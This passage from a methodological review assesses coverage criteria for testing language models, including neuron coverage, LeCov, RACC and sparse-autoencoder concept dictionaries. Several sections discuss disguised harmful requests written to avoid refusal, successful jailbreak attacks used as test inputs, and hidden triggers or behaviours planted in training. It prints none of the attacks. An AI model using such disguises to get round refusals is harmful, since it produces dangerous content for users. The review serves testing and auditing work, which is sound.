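- Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, count a neuron as covered if it exceeds a threshold at any step while the model writes its answer.
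- Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, treat every position in the text as having its own neurons.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and the threshold is 0.75. The average is 0.5 and the last activation is 0, so the neuron counts as covered only if a single high activation is enough. Four more tokens with an activation of 0 would halve the average to 0.25. Averaging therefore tends to miss a neuron that responds strongly to one word, especially in a long text.

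Counting positions separately avoids this but makes the list much longer. For BERT, a 2018 model that reads up to 128 tokens in this set-up, it gives about 1.3 million neuron outputs and 2.4 million attention weights. The paper's figure of 0.1 million neuron outputs is not multiplied by the number of layers. Inserting a word at the start of a sentence also moves every later word to a new position, so a test suite can gain coverage from almost the same text.

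Sekhon and colleagues shorten the list by ignoring words that matter little to the model's answers. They then shrank test suites for BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, by discarding sentences that added too little coverage, which removed more than 60% of the sentences on average. They report that the failure rate among the remaining sentences was 13.8 percentage points higher for BERT and 7.3 points higher for RoBERTa, but these figures use the best of ten settings for each kind of test. Averaged over all ten settings, the failure rate rose by 1.6 points for BERT and fell by 1.9 for RoBERTa. Selecting sentences at random should leave the rate unchanged on average.

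### Cost and training ranges

Ren and colleagues estimated how the computation each criterion requires grows with the size of the model. In this summary of their results, s is the number of tests, m the number of neurons in the model, n the number in one layer, and C(n, t) the number of ways to choose t neurons from that layer.

| Criterion | Main work | Included in their study? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | s × m | yes |
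| K-multisection | s × k × m, plus a pass over the training data | yes |
| Boundary, strong activation | about s × m, plus a pass over the training data | yes |
| Top-k coverage and patterns | s × n log n per layer | no |
| NLC | about s × n²/2 per layer | yes |
| Causality-aware, three layers | about s × n²/2 per layer used, plus a test for each link | yes |
| Sign-sign | s(s − 1) × m² | no |
| t-way combinations | s × t × C(n, t) per layer | no |
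| Paths through k layers | s × k × the product of the k layer widths | no |

Sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs, so 5,000 tests require about 12.5 million comparisons. But the amount of computation doesn't explain all the exclusions, because the study left out top-k coverage and included NLC, which takes more. Ren and colleagues class combinatorial coverage as exponential, which is true as t increases, but with t = 2 the work grows only with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 33.5 million two-way states, compared with 16.8 million entries in NLC's covariance matrix.

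The pass over the training data is a bigger obstacle. Zhou and colleagues rule out k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and surprise coverage because running a large model on all its training data would take too long. They give the example of 8,000 prompts, by their estimate 0.0002% of the training data, whose internal activations took 5.2 terabytes to store. The range-based criteria need much less storage, since a tester keeps only the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. But the model still has to process the training data, which outside testers often can't get.

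*RACC* (2026) repeats the conclusion that only five neuron-level criteria suit large language models, and proposes criteria based on safety-related representations instead. But Ren and colleagues ran four of the criteria that Zhou and colleagues had ruled out, on models with up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Their results suggest that the ranges came from a fairly small sample. If 5,000 texts set a neuron's range, another 5,000 similar texts have a 50% chance of containing one that exceeds it. With 25,000 texts, the chance is about 17%. The smallest training set for their classification tasks had 25,000 texts, yet 45% to 50% of neurons exceeded their range on 5,000 ordinary test texts. Ranges exceeded this often in ordinary use describe the model's normal behaviour poorly.

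### Errors or just new text?

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest study so far. They describe it as the first to examine the traditional criteria on transformer language models, although Sekhon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had already tried some of them. They measured seven criteria, counting NLC and NLC+ separately, on six models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They trained these models further on four classification tasks (the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a film review, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another) and two writing tasks, translation and summarisation.

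To test whether coverage responds to errors, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set: a "noise" version, whose alterations left the model's answers unchanged, and an "error" version, whose alterations changed them. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a pair of questions made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the model classify two different questions as having the same meaning.

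The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the coverage of the original texts, averaged across decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA.

| Criterion | Noise | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

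Harmless alterations therefore account for most of the increase. The paper's main figure for the extra coverage from errors is 0.32%, but it also gives 0.28%. The 33 printed results, for three types of model and eleven versions of the criteria, average about 0.23 percentage points if a change of 0.01 in NLC counts as one point. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 cases, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the attacks kept altering a text until the answer changed, so the versions that caused errors may also contain larger alterations.

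The number of texts is enough to explain the strong activation coverage result. If 5,000 texts set the ranges, 10,000 similar texts should push about 67% of neurons above the top of their range. With the error texts added, the classification scores were between 62% and 70%.

### Diversity and class balance

The criteria did better at recognising varied suites. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one as large as the original set and one larger. They give the subset's size as 100 texts in one place and a tenth of the original set in another. Like Yuan and colleagues in their earlier work on images, they expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest.

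The paper's abstract reports 26 successes in 33 cases, but these are only the classification tasks. The result tables show another 18 in 22 for the writing tasks, which makes 44 of 55, although the paper gives the total as 44 of 56. One of the 44 was wrongly counted as a success, because NLC+ on T5 scored 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger set of near-copies. The correct total is therefore 43 of 55.

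Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that such rankings are correct by construction, and this assumption affects how NLC is judged. NLC scored the original texts highest in all five cases, but it ranked the larger set of near-copies above the smaller one only once. Ren and colleagues count the other four cases as failures, but a tester who wanted a score that ignored repetition might prefer NLC's ranking.

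Comparing only sets of equal size avoids this problem. The original texts scored higher than the near-copies in 52 of 55 cases, and the other three were ties at or near 100%. This is good evidence that coverage can detect heavy repetition in a suite, though a tool that compared the texts themselves might detect it too.

To test class balance, Ren and colleagues compared the coverage of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. Two of the exceptions were ties near 100% neuron coverage, and the third involved NLC+, which depends on the order of the tests. The suites differed greatly in class mix, like the digit suites in Usman and colleagues' experiment, so the results don't show whether coverage would distinguish an equal split from a 90 to 10 split.

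### Does guidance produce more errors?

Ren and colleagues also generated 10,000 new texts from 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions of this method kept texts that raised coverage and altered them again. This table shows how many of the 10,000 texts changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
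| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match any of its result tables.) In the writing tasks, unguided changes lowered a standard measure of similarity to a reference text by 7.11%, and guided changes by 10.65%.

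The comparison probably overstates the value of coverage. Ren and colleagues describe the unguided version as making random changes to the starting texts, while the guided version could change the same text repeatedly. With three criteria, a text had three ways to qualify for further changes. Repeated changes are more likely to alter the model's answer, but they are also more likely to alter the text's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct.

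The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The largest, LLaMA, dates from 2023. Results were similar for BERT, T5 and LLaMA, which range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but all three were doing narrow tasks after further training, so the results are weak evidence about a much larger general-purpose assistant.

### Harmful requests

Zhou and colleagues studied models in a setting closer to everyday use. They tested four models, ranging from 125 million to 27 billion parameters, on ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, plainly harmful requests, and harmful requests disguised to avoid refusal. They argued that a good criterion should respond little to paraphrases and strongly to disguised requests.

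The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts of another kind. The table shows the relative increase in each score for the attention layers, averaged over the four models. TensorFuzz coverage is the number of clusters that the activations form.

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Disguised requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
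| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Top-1 patterns couldn't separate the two kinds of prompt because nearly every prompt had its own pattern, so a third more prompts produced a third more patterns. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-10 coverage, which gave the most consistent results across models, but neuron coverage needed a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest. Neuron coverage was also much less sensitive in the feed-forward layers, where the disguised requests raised it by only 3.0%.

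Neuron coverage in the attention layers still rose by an average of 10.7% when disguised requests replaced 500 of the ordinary questions, so suite size doesn't explain the result. Plainly harmful requests left coverage almost unchanged, with an average fall of 0.1%. This suggests that the rise came more from the unusual wording of the disguises than from harmful content. Two of the models had no safety training and so had little refusal behaviour to bypass, yet adding the disguised requests raised coverage most in one of them. Harmless prompts with equally elaborate wording would have been a useful control.

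Activations can still help detect attacks. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier that used the number of active neurons in each block to recognise disguised requests. The classifier was 93.6% accurate on average across three models. A developer could use a classifier like this to screen prompts, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour a test suite has elicited.

### Criteria for text as it is written

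All of these measurements come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Xie and colleagues designed LeCov's nine criteria to include the steps of the answer as well:

- **Attention (four criteria).** At every step, the tester summarises each head's output by its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much they include extremes). The tester divides the range of that summary into k sections and counts the sections reached, for a score of sections reached / (k × number of heads).
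- **Feed-forward neurons (three criteria).** A neuron is covered if it exceeds a threshold at any step, if it exceeds the threshold at more than r steps of one answer, or if it is among the k most active in its layer at any step.
- **Uncertainty (two criteria).** The tester divides into sections either the average likelihood of the output or its entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally probable. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69.

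Xie and colleagues tested the criteria on two sizes of LLaMA-2 and on Vicuna, another open model. They generated 1,000 prompts from questions in one, two, three or all categories of a truthfulness test, and coverage on every criterion was highest with all the categories. On the smaller LLaMA-2, top-k coverage rose from 18.8% with one category to 32.1% with all of them.

Counting every step makes scores depend on answer length. If a neuron is active at a random 1% of steps, a 10-token answer has about a 10% chance of covering it and a 300-token answer has about a 95% chance. A suite that prompts long answers could therefore score well even if those answers vary little.

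LeCov also guided a search for false or toxic answers. Averaged over four datasets, 76% of the guided tests on the smaller LLaMA-2 produced such an answer, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. On Vicuna the figures were 49% and 43%. One of the baselines kept prompts at random, which is a better control than the one Ren and colleagues used. But the search could delete words or swap them, a change that Ren and colleagues avoided because it can reverse who did what in a sentence. Some altered questions may no longer have had a clear right answer.

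### One prompt, many answers

Running an input once through an ordinary classifier shows everything the network will do with it. A language model usually samples its next token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of every 1,000 answers to a question. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that advice, but repeating the prompt adds nothing to a coverage score based on the prompt's activations, because the first run already produces all of them.

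Recording activations while the model answers, as LeCov does, captures differences between the sampled answers but misses answers that were never sampled. With only ten plausible choices at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers. Many of these mean the same thing, while a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. A tester interested in behaviour therefore has to group answers by meaning, which activation counts don't do.

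Zhou and colleagues measured coverage for ten tokens after the prompt, always taking the most probable token instead of sampling. In the three larger models, disguised requests and paraphrases became harder to tell apart by coverage as the answers continued. They concluded that the last token of the prompt is the best place to measure. It may be the best place to distinguish kinds of prompt, but a tester who measures only there would miss anything that depends on which answer the model writes.

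Conversations add more possibilities because each answer becomes part of the input for the next turn. The message "Yes, go ahead" may be harmless after a question about a recipe but dangerous after an offer to delete files. If a user can give five kinds of reply at each of ten turns, there are almost 10 million possible sequences of replies, not counting differences in the model's answers. A suite of single prompts reaches none of the states that arise later in a conversation. If the tester averages activations over the whole conversation, a brief but important change near the end has little effect on the score.

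## Can coverage be measured over the concepts a model has learned?

Some recent criteria count the concepts a language model has learned and list the ones that the tests leave out. A tester might learn, for example, that no test mentions tax fraud. This is more helpful than learning that neuron 2,117 is uncovered, because the tester can't tell from that what prompt to write next.

### Concepts as directions

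For each token, a layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Suppose the list has two numbers, and text about theft gives (3, 4) while text about the weather gives (4, −3). The first number is high for both, but the projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for theft and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for the weather. The projection measures how strongly the concept is present.

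Principal component analysis subtracts the average from a collection of activations and finds the direction along which they spread most. Each later direction is the one with the greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. A direction may not correspond to a single concept. If the theft texts were also longer than the others, the first direction might mix theft with length. The method can also find at most 99 directions from 100 texts, however many neurons the layer has.

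A sparse autoencoder can find far more. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a common version. For a list of activations x and a matrix W with many more columns than x has numbers:

z = relu(xW)

x̂ = zWᵀ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The numbers in z are the features. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x from the features, and the second penalises having many features active at once. λ sets the balance between them.

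Such a network can find three concepts in a list of only two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When the first concept appears with strength 4, x is (4, 0). Multiplying x by each of the three directions gives 4, −2 and −2, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Only the first feature is active, and it rebuilds x exactly. Researchers call representing more concepts than the list has numbers superposition. It works less well when concepts occur together. If the first two both appear with strength 4, their features are only 2 each.

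Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. The labelled features form a concept dictionary, which can have tens of thousands of entries.

### Coverage of harmful requests

*RACC* uses principal components to measure how thoroughly a suite of harmful requests tests a model's refusals. The tester first collects 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, with equal numbers from each category of harm. The tester then records the activations they produce in a middle layer and keeps the 64 main directions. Writing h(x) for the activations of prompt x, μ₀ for the calibration average and vⱼ for direction j, the prompt's score on that direction is

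fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

The tester also sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters according to their 64 scores. Three criteria then count single concepts, and three count combinations:

| Criterion | What a test prompt covers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | each direction on which it scores above 5 | 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | the two directions on which it scores highest | 64 |
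| Feature intensity coverage | one of ten sections of each direction's range | 640 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | the cluster with the nearest centre | 32 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | each pair of directions on which it scores above 2.5 | 2,016 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | the nearest cluster, if its centre is more than 8 away | 32 |

Most of these criteria are familiar ones applied to directions instead of neurons. They count items on a fixed list that is short enough to use with a large model.

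The paper calls fⱼ(x) a magnitude, but the formula gives a signed number, and principal component analysis doesn't determine the sign. If vⱼ is a valid direction, so is −vⱼ. A prompt that scores −6 leaves the direction uncovered, but it would count as covering it if the analysis had returned −vⱼ instead. Taking the absolute value of fⱼ(x) would solve this.

To test the criteria, the researchers added four kinds of prompt to suites drawn from two benchmarks of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. They wanted new harmful prompts to raise the score, and prompts that had succeeded in getting a harmful answer to raise it most. Rephrased copies and harmless prompts should make little difference. These are the average increases over three models, with the six RACC criteria averaged together and compared with the average of five neuron criteria:

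| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |
| Rephrased copies | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |

Suite size doesn't explain the difference. When harmless prompts replaced harmful ones on SorryBench, the RACC average fell by 4.9% while the neuron average rose by 16.8%.

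The researchers call the neuron scores misleading for this reason. But a harmless question can put the model into states that harmful requests don't, and a general coverage score should count those states. Harmless questions hardly change the RACC score because the tester has decided in advance which concepts count. This makes RACC useful for a suite of harmful requests, but not for finding harmless questions that the model wrongly refuses. The neuron average also combines very different results. On SorryBench, harmless prompts raised neuron coverage by only 0.56%, because it was already close to 100%, but increased the number of top-k patterns by 41%.

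RACC was better than the neuron criteria at choosing which prompts to run. The researchers built pools in which half the prompts were harmless or rephrased, and ranked batches by how much they raised coverage. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the top half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. The neuron criteria therefore did worse than picking batches at random, which would give about 50%.

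### Where the order breaks down

The individual RACC criteria don't always follow the expected order, even when averaged over the three models:

- On SorryBench, safety feature coverage rose by 5.18% with new harmful prompts but by 5.01% with successful attacks.
- Cluster boundary coverage fell by 0.39% on SorryBench when successful attacks replaced ordinary harmful prompts.
- On ORBench, rephrased copies raised top-k feature coverage by 15.36%, slightly more than the 15.19% from new prompts.

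The results were worse when the researchers varied the thresholds, k and the number of sections for one model, Vicuna. In 15 of 18 cases, their figures show that successful attacks raised the single-concept criteria less than new harmful prompts did, although they wrote that attacks consistently raised them more. The evidence that RACC recognises irrelevant prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it recognises successful attacks.

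Even the first of these has an exception. The prompt that added most to pairwise coverage in one ORBench suite was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above 2.5 on 24 directions and so covered all 276 pairs of them. ORBench lists it among harmful prompts, but most people would consider it an ordinary question. Evidently, a prompt that mentions a harm can activate many safety-related directions even when the user isn't asking for help with that harm.

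The calibration prompts came from the same benchmarks as the tests, which gave RACC an advantage. In a separate experiment, the researchers calibrated RACC on two ORBench categories and compared suites from those categories with suites from others. The average score was 25% lower when the categories didn't match. They take this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. The result also means that a suite testing a kind of harm missing from the calibration set gets a low score, even though developers may need that suite most.

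The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and one check used a model with 13 billion. The larger model gave similar results for harmless prompts. On ORBench, however, successful attacks and new harmful prompts raised its average RACC score by nearly the same amount (5.14% and 5.04%).

### Missing concepts in benchmarks

Calibration requires someone to choose the topic. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every concept in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Its method, Competency Gaps, looks for concepts that benchmarks leave out and concepts on which a model does badly.

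For each benchmark item i, they average the activation of concept c over the item's tokens. This average, a(c, i), stops long items from dominating. For a benchmark b and a dictionary of K concepts, coverage is then

coverage(b, c) = Σᵢ a(c, i) / [(1/K) Σ_c′ Σᵢ a(c′, i)]

where i runs over the items in the benchmark and c′ over all the concepts. The score compares the total activation of one concept with the average for all concepts. If a benchmark activates three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the average is 3 and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The score for a set of benchmarks is the average over the individual benchmarks.

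A concept scores 1 when the benchmark tests it an average amount, so the score measures balance across concepts rather than how complete the testing is. It also isn't monotonic, because adding items can lower a concept's score. If new items raise the first concept's total from 6 to 12, the average becomes 5 and the second concept's score drops from 1 to 0.6, although the benchmark still contains every item that tested it.

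Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. A few concepts had very high coverage scores, but most scored low. One of the highest-scoring concepts was labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", while one of the lowest was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay.

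They classed 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, as missing from all ten benchmarks, meaning that their combined scores were close to zero. These include explaining why the assistant needs more information, describing its limitations, and complying with regulations. A tester can read this list and decide which gaps matter.

Some of the gaps may arise because the formula averages activations over a benchmark item's input. A concept such as explaining a limitation might become active mainly while the model writes its answer, and would then look untested even if the benchmark often led to such explanations.

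Many other gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover football. All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts in the dictionary, but another language model judged only 4.9% to 34.5% of them relevant to any given benchmark. Benchmarks also missed concepts within their own subjects, which is a more useful finding. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, did not cover assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. In a separate analysis with another model, SWE-Bench, which tests software engineering, had little coverage of compilers or computer security, consistent with its twelve source projects, which include neither.

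### Does the method find real gaps?

To find weak areas of the model, Bohacek and colleagues give each concept an average of the model's benchmark scores, weighted by how active the concept was:

performance(b, c) = Σᵢ m(i) a(c, i) / Σᵢ a(c, i)

where m(i) is the model's score on item i. If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its performance is 0.75. A low result may mean that the model handles the concept badly, or only that the concept appears in hard questions.

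The method found several weaknesses that earlier researchers had described, such as trouble with dates and a tendency to please the user instead of setting boundaries. This is encouraging, but the list of results was long and so was likely to include some known weaknesses, and people interpreted it with another language model's help.

The researchers ran three further tests of how stable the scores are. In the first, they dropped a random 20% of each benchmark's items, 100 times. The standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. Coverage averages 1 by definition, so 0.025 is small for a typical concept. But it is little evidence that coverage scores near zero are stable, and those scores determine which concepts are listed as missing.

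The second test used a dictionary from a different model, Gemma 2, in place of Llama's. The distributions had similar shapes and the same themes appeared, but the concepts didn't match one to one.

For the third, they found that removing 100 items closely tied to the model's best concepts lowered median performance by 0.6%, while removing items tied to its worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. The weighting makes changes in these directions likely, because an item that the model gets right raises the performance of every concept active in it.

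None of these tests shows that filling a gap reveals new failures. To find out, someone would have to write test questions for the missing concepts, write an equal number without using the list, and compare how many mistakes the model makes on each set.

### Filling gaps in training data

Researchers have tried something similar with training data. Li and colleagues define feature activation coverage as

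FAC = number of relevant features active in the training texts / number active in a large reference collection

A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds a threshold on any token, and a language model selects the features relevant to the task. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the training texts activate 120 of them, coverage is 60% and 80 features are missing.

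(The published formula doesn't require the two sets of features to overlap. Training texts that activated 100 of the 200 reference features and 100 others would score 100%, with half the reference features still missing. The separate list of missing features doesn't have this problem.)

For each missing feature, Li and colleagues first have a language model write a few texts from the feature's label. They then show the model two of these texts as examples, one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The model writes new texts, and they keep those that pass the threshold.

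On detecting toxic requests, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance. With the total fixed at 200 texts, detection improved steadily as those texts covered 30%, 60%, 90% and then all of the missing features, so the improvement isn't explained by suite size, which confounds many studies of test coverage. For following instructions, 2,000 texts made this way gave roughly the same result as 300,000 from a rival method.

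This is the best evidence that gaps in a concept dictionary can matter in practice, but it concerns training. Training on a text that activates a missing feature changes the model, whereas running a test does not, and the test may activate the feature without causing a mistake. Li and colleagues also used features from a single layer, which they say may be insufficient for complicated reasoning because it depends on several layers.

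### The limits of a dictionary

A dictionary can list only concepts that the model represents and that the autoencoder has found. If a driving assistant has never formed a concept of an overturned lorry, the dictionary has no feature for it, so measuring coverage over the dictionary can't reveal that the concept is missing. It also can't reveal a hidden trigger that was absent from the text used to train the autoencoder.

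The list also changes with the dictionary. Bohacek and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether autoencoders find stable concepts. Training starts from random weights, and different sets of features can rebuild the same activations about equally well, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries for one model. Dictionaries also differ in how finely they divide a subject. Llama's has a concept for explaining how long something takes, while the closest concept in Gemma's covers dates and number sequences in general. Suppose one dictionary has a single concept for time and another has separate concepts for historical dates, cooking times and deadlines. A test suite that mentions only historical dates would cover the single time concept in the first dictionary but only one of the three in the second.

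Some features don't stand for a single concept. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) shows one Gemma feature that responds to passages about Gaelic festivals, a church chancel and spectroscopy. One of these passages would be enough to count the feature as covered, whatever its label.

An active concept also needn't influence the answer. The prompt "please respect my boundaries" may activate a model's concept of boundaries whether or not the model then respects them. Two prompts that activate the same concepts can still get different answers, as can two images that activate the same neurons.

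Researchers can test a feature's influence by steering, which means strengthening the feature while the model writes. Joshi and colleagues report that steering is unstable and often works less well than changing the prompt. In one example, moderately strengthening a "dog" feature produced a jumble of words about dogs and stray characters. This may partly reflect a poor choice of strength, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include preliminary work that uses features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer the model. A coverage criterion could use such predictions to leave out features that are active but have little effect.

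### Are neurons meaningful after all?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Studies of language models in 2023 were even more discouraging. In one, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original examples, now thinks most neurons have an understandable job. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

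The essay attributes much of the apparent mixing to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letter pair. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. The cat and car neuron has a similar explanation. It responded to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

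Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one considers a single job. *Media Monitor* also describes two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection would stand even if the 90% figure were right, because a neuron can have a clear label while its part in a long calculation remains unknown.

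*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of Cammarata's case with a different measurement. It looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but the answers to both involve the name John.

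Other results suggest that dictionaries have less of an advantage over neurons than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons in feed-forward layers describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, also concludes that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

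A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a tester who wants to cover combinations of neurons has many more to cover in a larger model.

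If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, a tester could label and count them directly. Everyone testing the model would then use the same list, without having to train a dictionary. But this wouldn't fix neuron coverage as researchers have defined it. A question about the Gospel would cover the "John" neuron, so a later question about the password-cracking program would add nothing for that neuron, even though a safety tester cares about the two answers for very different reasons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so covering one neuron related to a fact doesn't test whether the model knows it.

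Neurons may be more useful for finding what later training has added. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, and reported that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. A dictionary made for the original model might have no entry for such a behaviour, but the tester's list of neurons already includes the ones that produce it. The auditor still has to identify which neurons have changed and find an input that triggers the behaviour.
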